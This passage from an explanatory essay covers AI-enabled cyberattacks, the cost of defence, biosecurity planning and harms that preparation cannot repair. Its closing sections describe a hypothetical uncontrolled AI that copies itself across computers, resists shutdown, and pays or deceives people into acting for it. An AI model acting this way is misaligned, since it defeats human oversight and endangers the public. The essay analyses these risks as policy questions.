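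Defenders also had only about three months' warning in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). This was still the case on 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the rise had begun in September. The attacks had therefore been under way for some time before officials recognised the trend.

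### When defence costs more

An attack may also be much cheaper than the defence against it. According to Epoch AI, it costs about $1,000 to turn a browser fix into a working attack with an open-weight model. If 100,000 organisations each pay a technician $50 for an hour's work installing the fix, the total is $5 million. Automatic updates remove most of this cost for ordinary computers, but an engineer can't restart a power station's control system whenever an update arrives. But a developer can protect millions of users by fixing a flaw once, an advantage attackers don't have.

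The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Part of the difficulty, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that a defensive system may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval in order to respond quickly enough. A mistake by a hospital's security software could then shut down the hospital, whereas an attacker loses little by breaking something accidentally.

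Skilled people are scarce too. Some security companies have turned away clients because they lack the capacity to deal with the rise in attacks (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*), although others dispute that the industry is struggling. Preparation that relies on hiring experts will reach large organisations first and leave small ones exposed.

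In biology the balance may favour attackers more strongly. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A cure must also be tested and manufactured, and better software does little to speed up either step. Protective equipment is a partial answer, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the attacker made.

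### Warnings that nobody acts on

Even a clear, early warning may achieve little. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. In their account, the people who could act may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack the money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate.

Britain's experience fits this explanation. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed the growing danger on vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated "for far too long". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes the exposure to "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, so most victims could have protected themselves without forecasting anything about AI.

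A company may also have commercial reasons to warn about its own model, because the warning advertises the model's capabilities and may lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. Governments would have more reason to trust a warning if independent testers had confirmed the capability. A government could also agree in advance on what a warning would trigger, such as extra money for vaccine factories or a deadline for replacing old systems.

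### The Belfer Center's biological plan

Many experts at a US government laboratory's biosecurity workshop thought the country was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before, according to a summary by the laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026). The most extensive recent plan for reducing that vulnerability is *Deterrence by Resilience*, from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving more people abilities that once belonged to state weapons programmes.

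The plan combines controls at the source with preparations for an attack that gets past them. Its prevention section covers general-purpose AI models, specialised biological models, biological data and DNA screening. The detection section describes the failures in disease monitoring that Covid-19 exposed, and proposes a system that runs continuously instead of one that officials assemble after an outbreak begins. Another section covers attribution, which means finding out who carried out an attack. The rest covers readiness, emergency response, and the ability of industry and other countries to keep functioning.

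"Deterrence by resilience" roughly means making an attack less attractive by limiting the damage it is likely to do. That could influence a government or an organised group with a political aim. It would matter less to someone who wanted to kill people and didn't care how many, but early detection and good treatment would still save lives after such an attack.

Sherwood-Randall, who advised President Biden on homeland security, discusses the plan in *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, which describes a world where people can design biological weapons with "a laptop and an AI account". The difficulties of the novices in Cambridge suggest that someone who can design such a weapon may still be unable to make it. But a country that waited for proof that untrained people could do both would have no time left to build factories or monitoring systems.

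### Harms that preparation does not cover

Preparation is most useful against harm that is frequent, repairable or limited in scale, such as fraud, most cyberattacks and small outbreaks, because defenders can learn from early cases and reduce the damage from later ones. Preparation is less useful where a single successful attack would be catastrophic. If anyone could make a weapon as destructive as the one Bostrom imagines, a society would have no early cases to learn from and might not recover.

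Some smaller harms are also hard to repair. People have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of children and of real people who did not consent. A court can punish the person responsible and order websites to remove the images, but it can't undo the humiliation or find every copy.

The largest gap concerns an AI system that acts on its own and that nobody can control. Toner leaves this danger out of the argument for adaptation because people have long dealt with criminals using new technology but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Defenders might also be unable to use their most advanced models against such a system, since those models could be just as hard to control.

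Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control mainly as a gradual process in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI. Rules that keep a person in charge of important decisions, with regular audits, could slow that process. Such rules would have little effect on a system that had copied itself to other computers and was resisting shutdown.

Controls on later steps might still slow an uncontrolled AI system, because it would also need money, computers and physical materials. Banks that check their customers and DNA companies that screen their orders could refuse it as they refuse criminals. But such a system could run many copies at once, keep trying for months and get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them, so checks that stop most human offenders might not stop it.

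Because this danger doesn't require anyone to intend harm, cheap training makes it worse. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if the leading companies recognised a model as uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, falling costs would let more and more people build one like it. If those companies also slowed down to work on safety, others would catch up sooner. For capabilities this dangerous, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict development itself, for instance by halting particular areas of research, and should prepare the means to do so.
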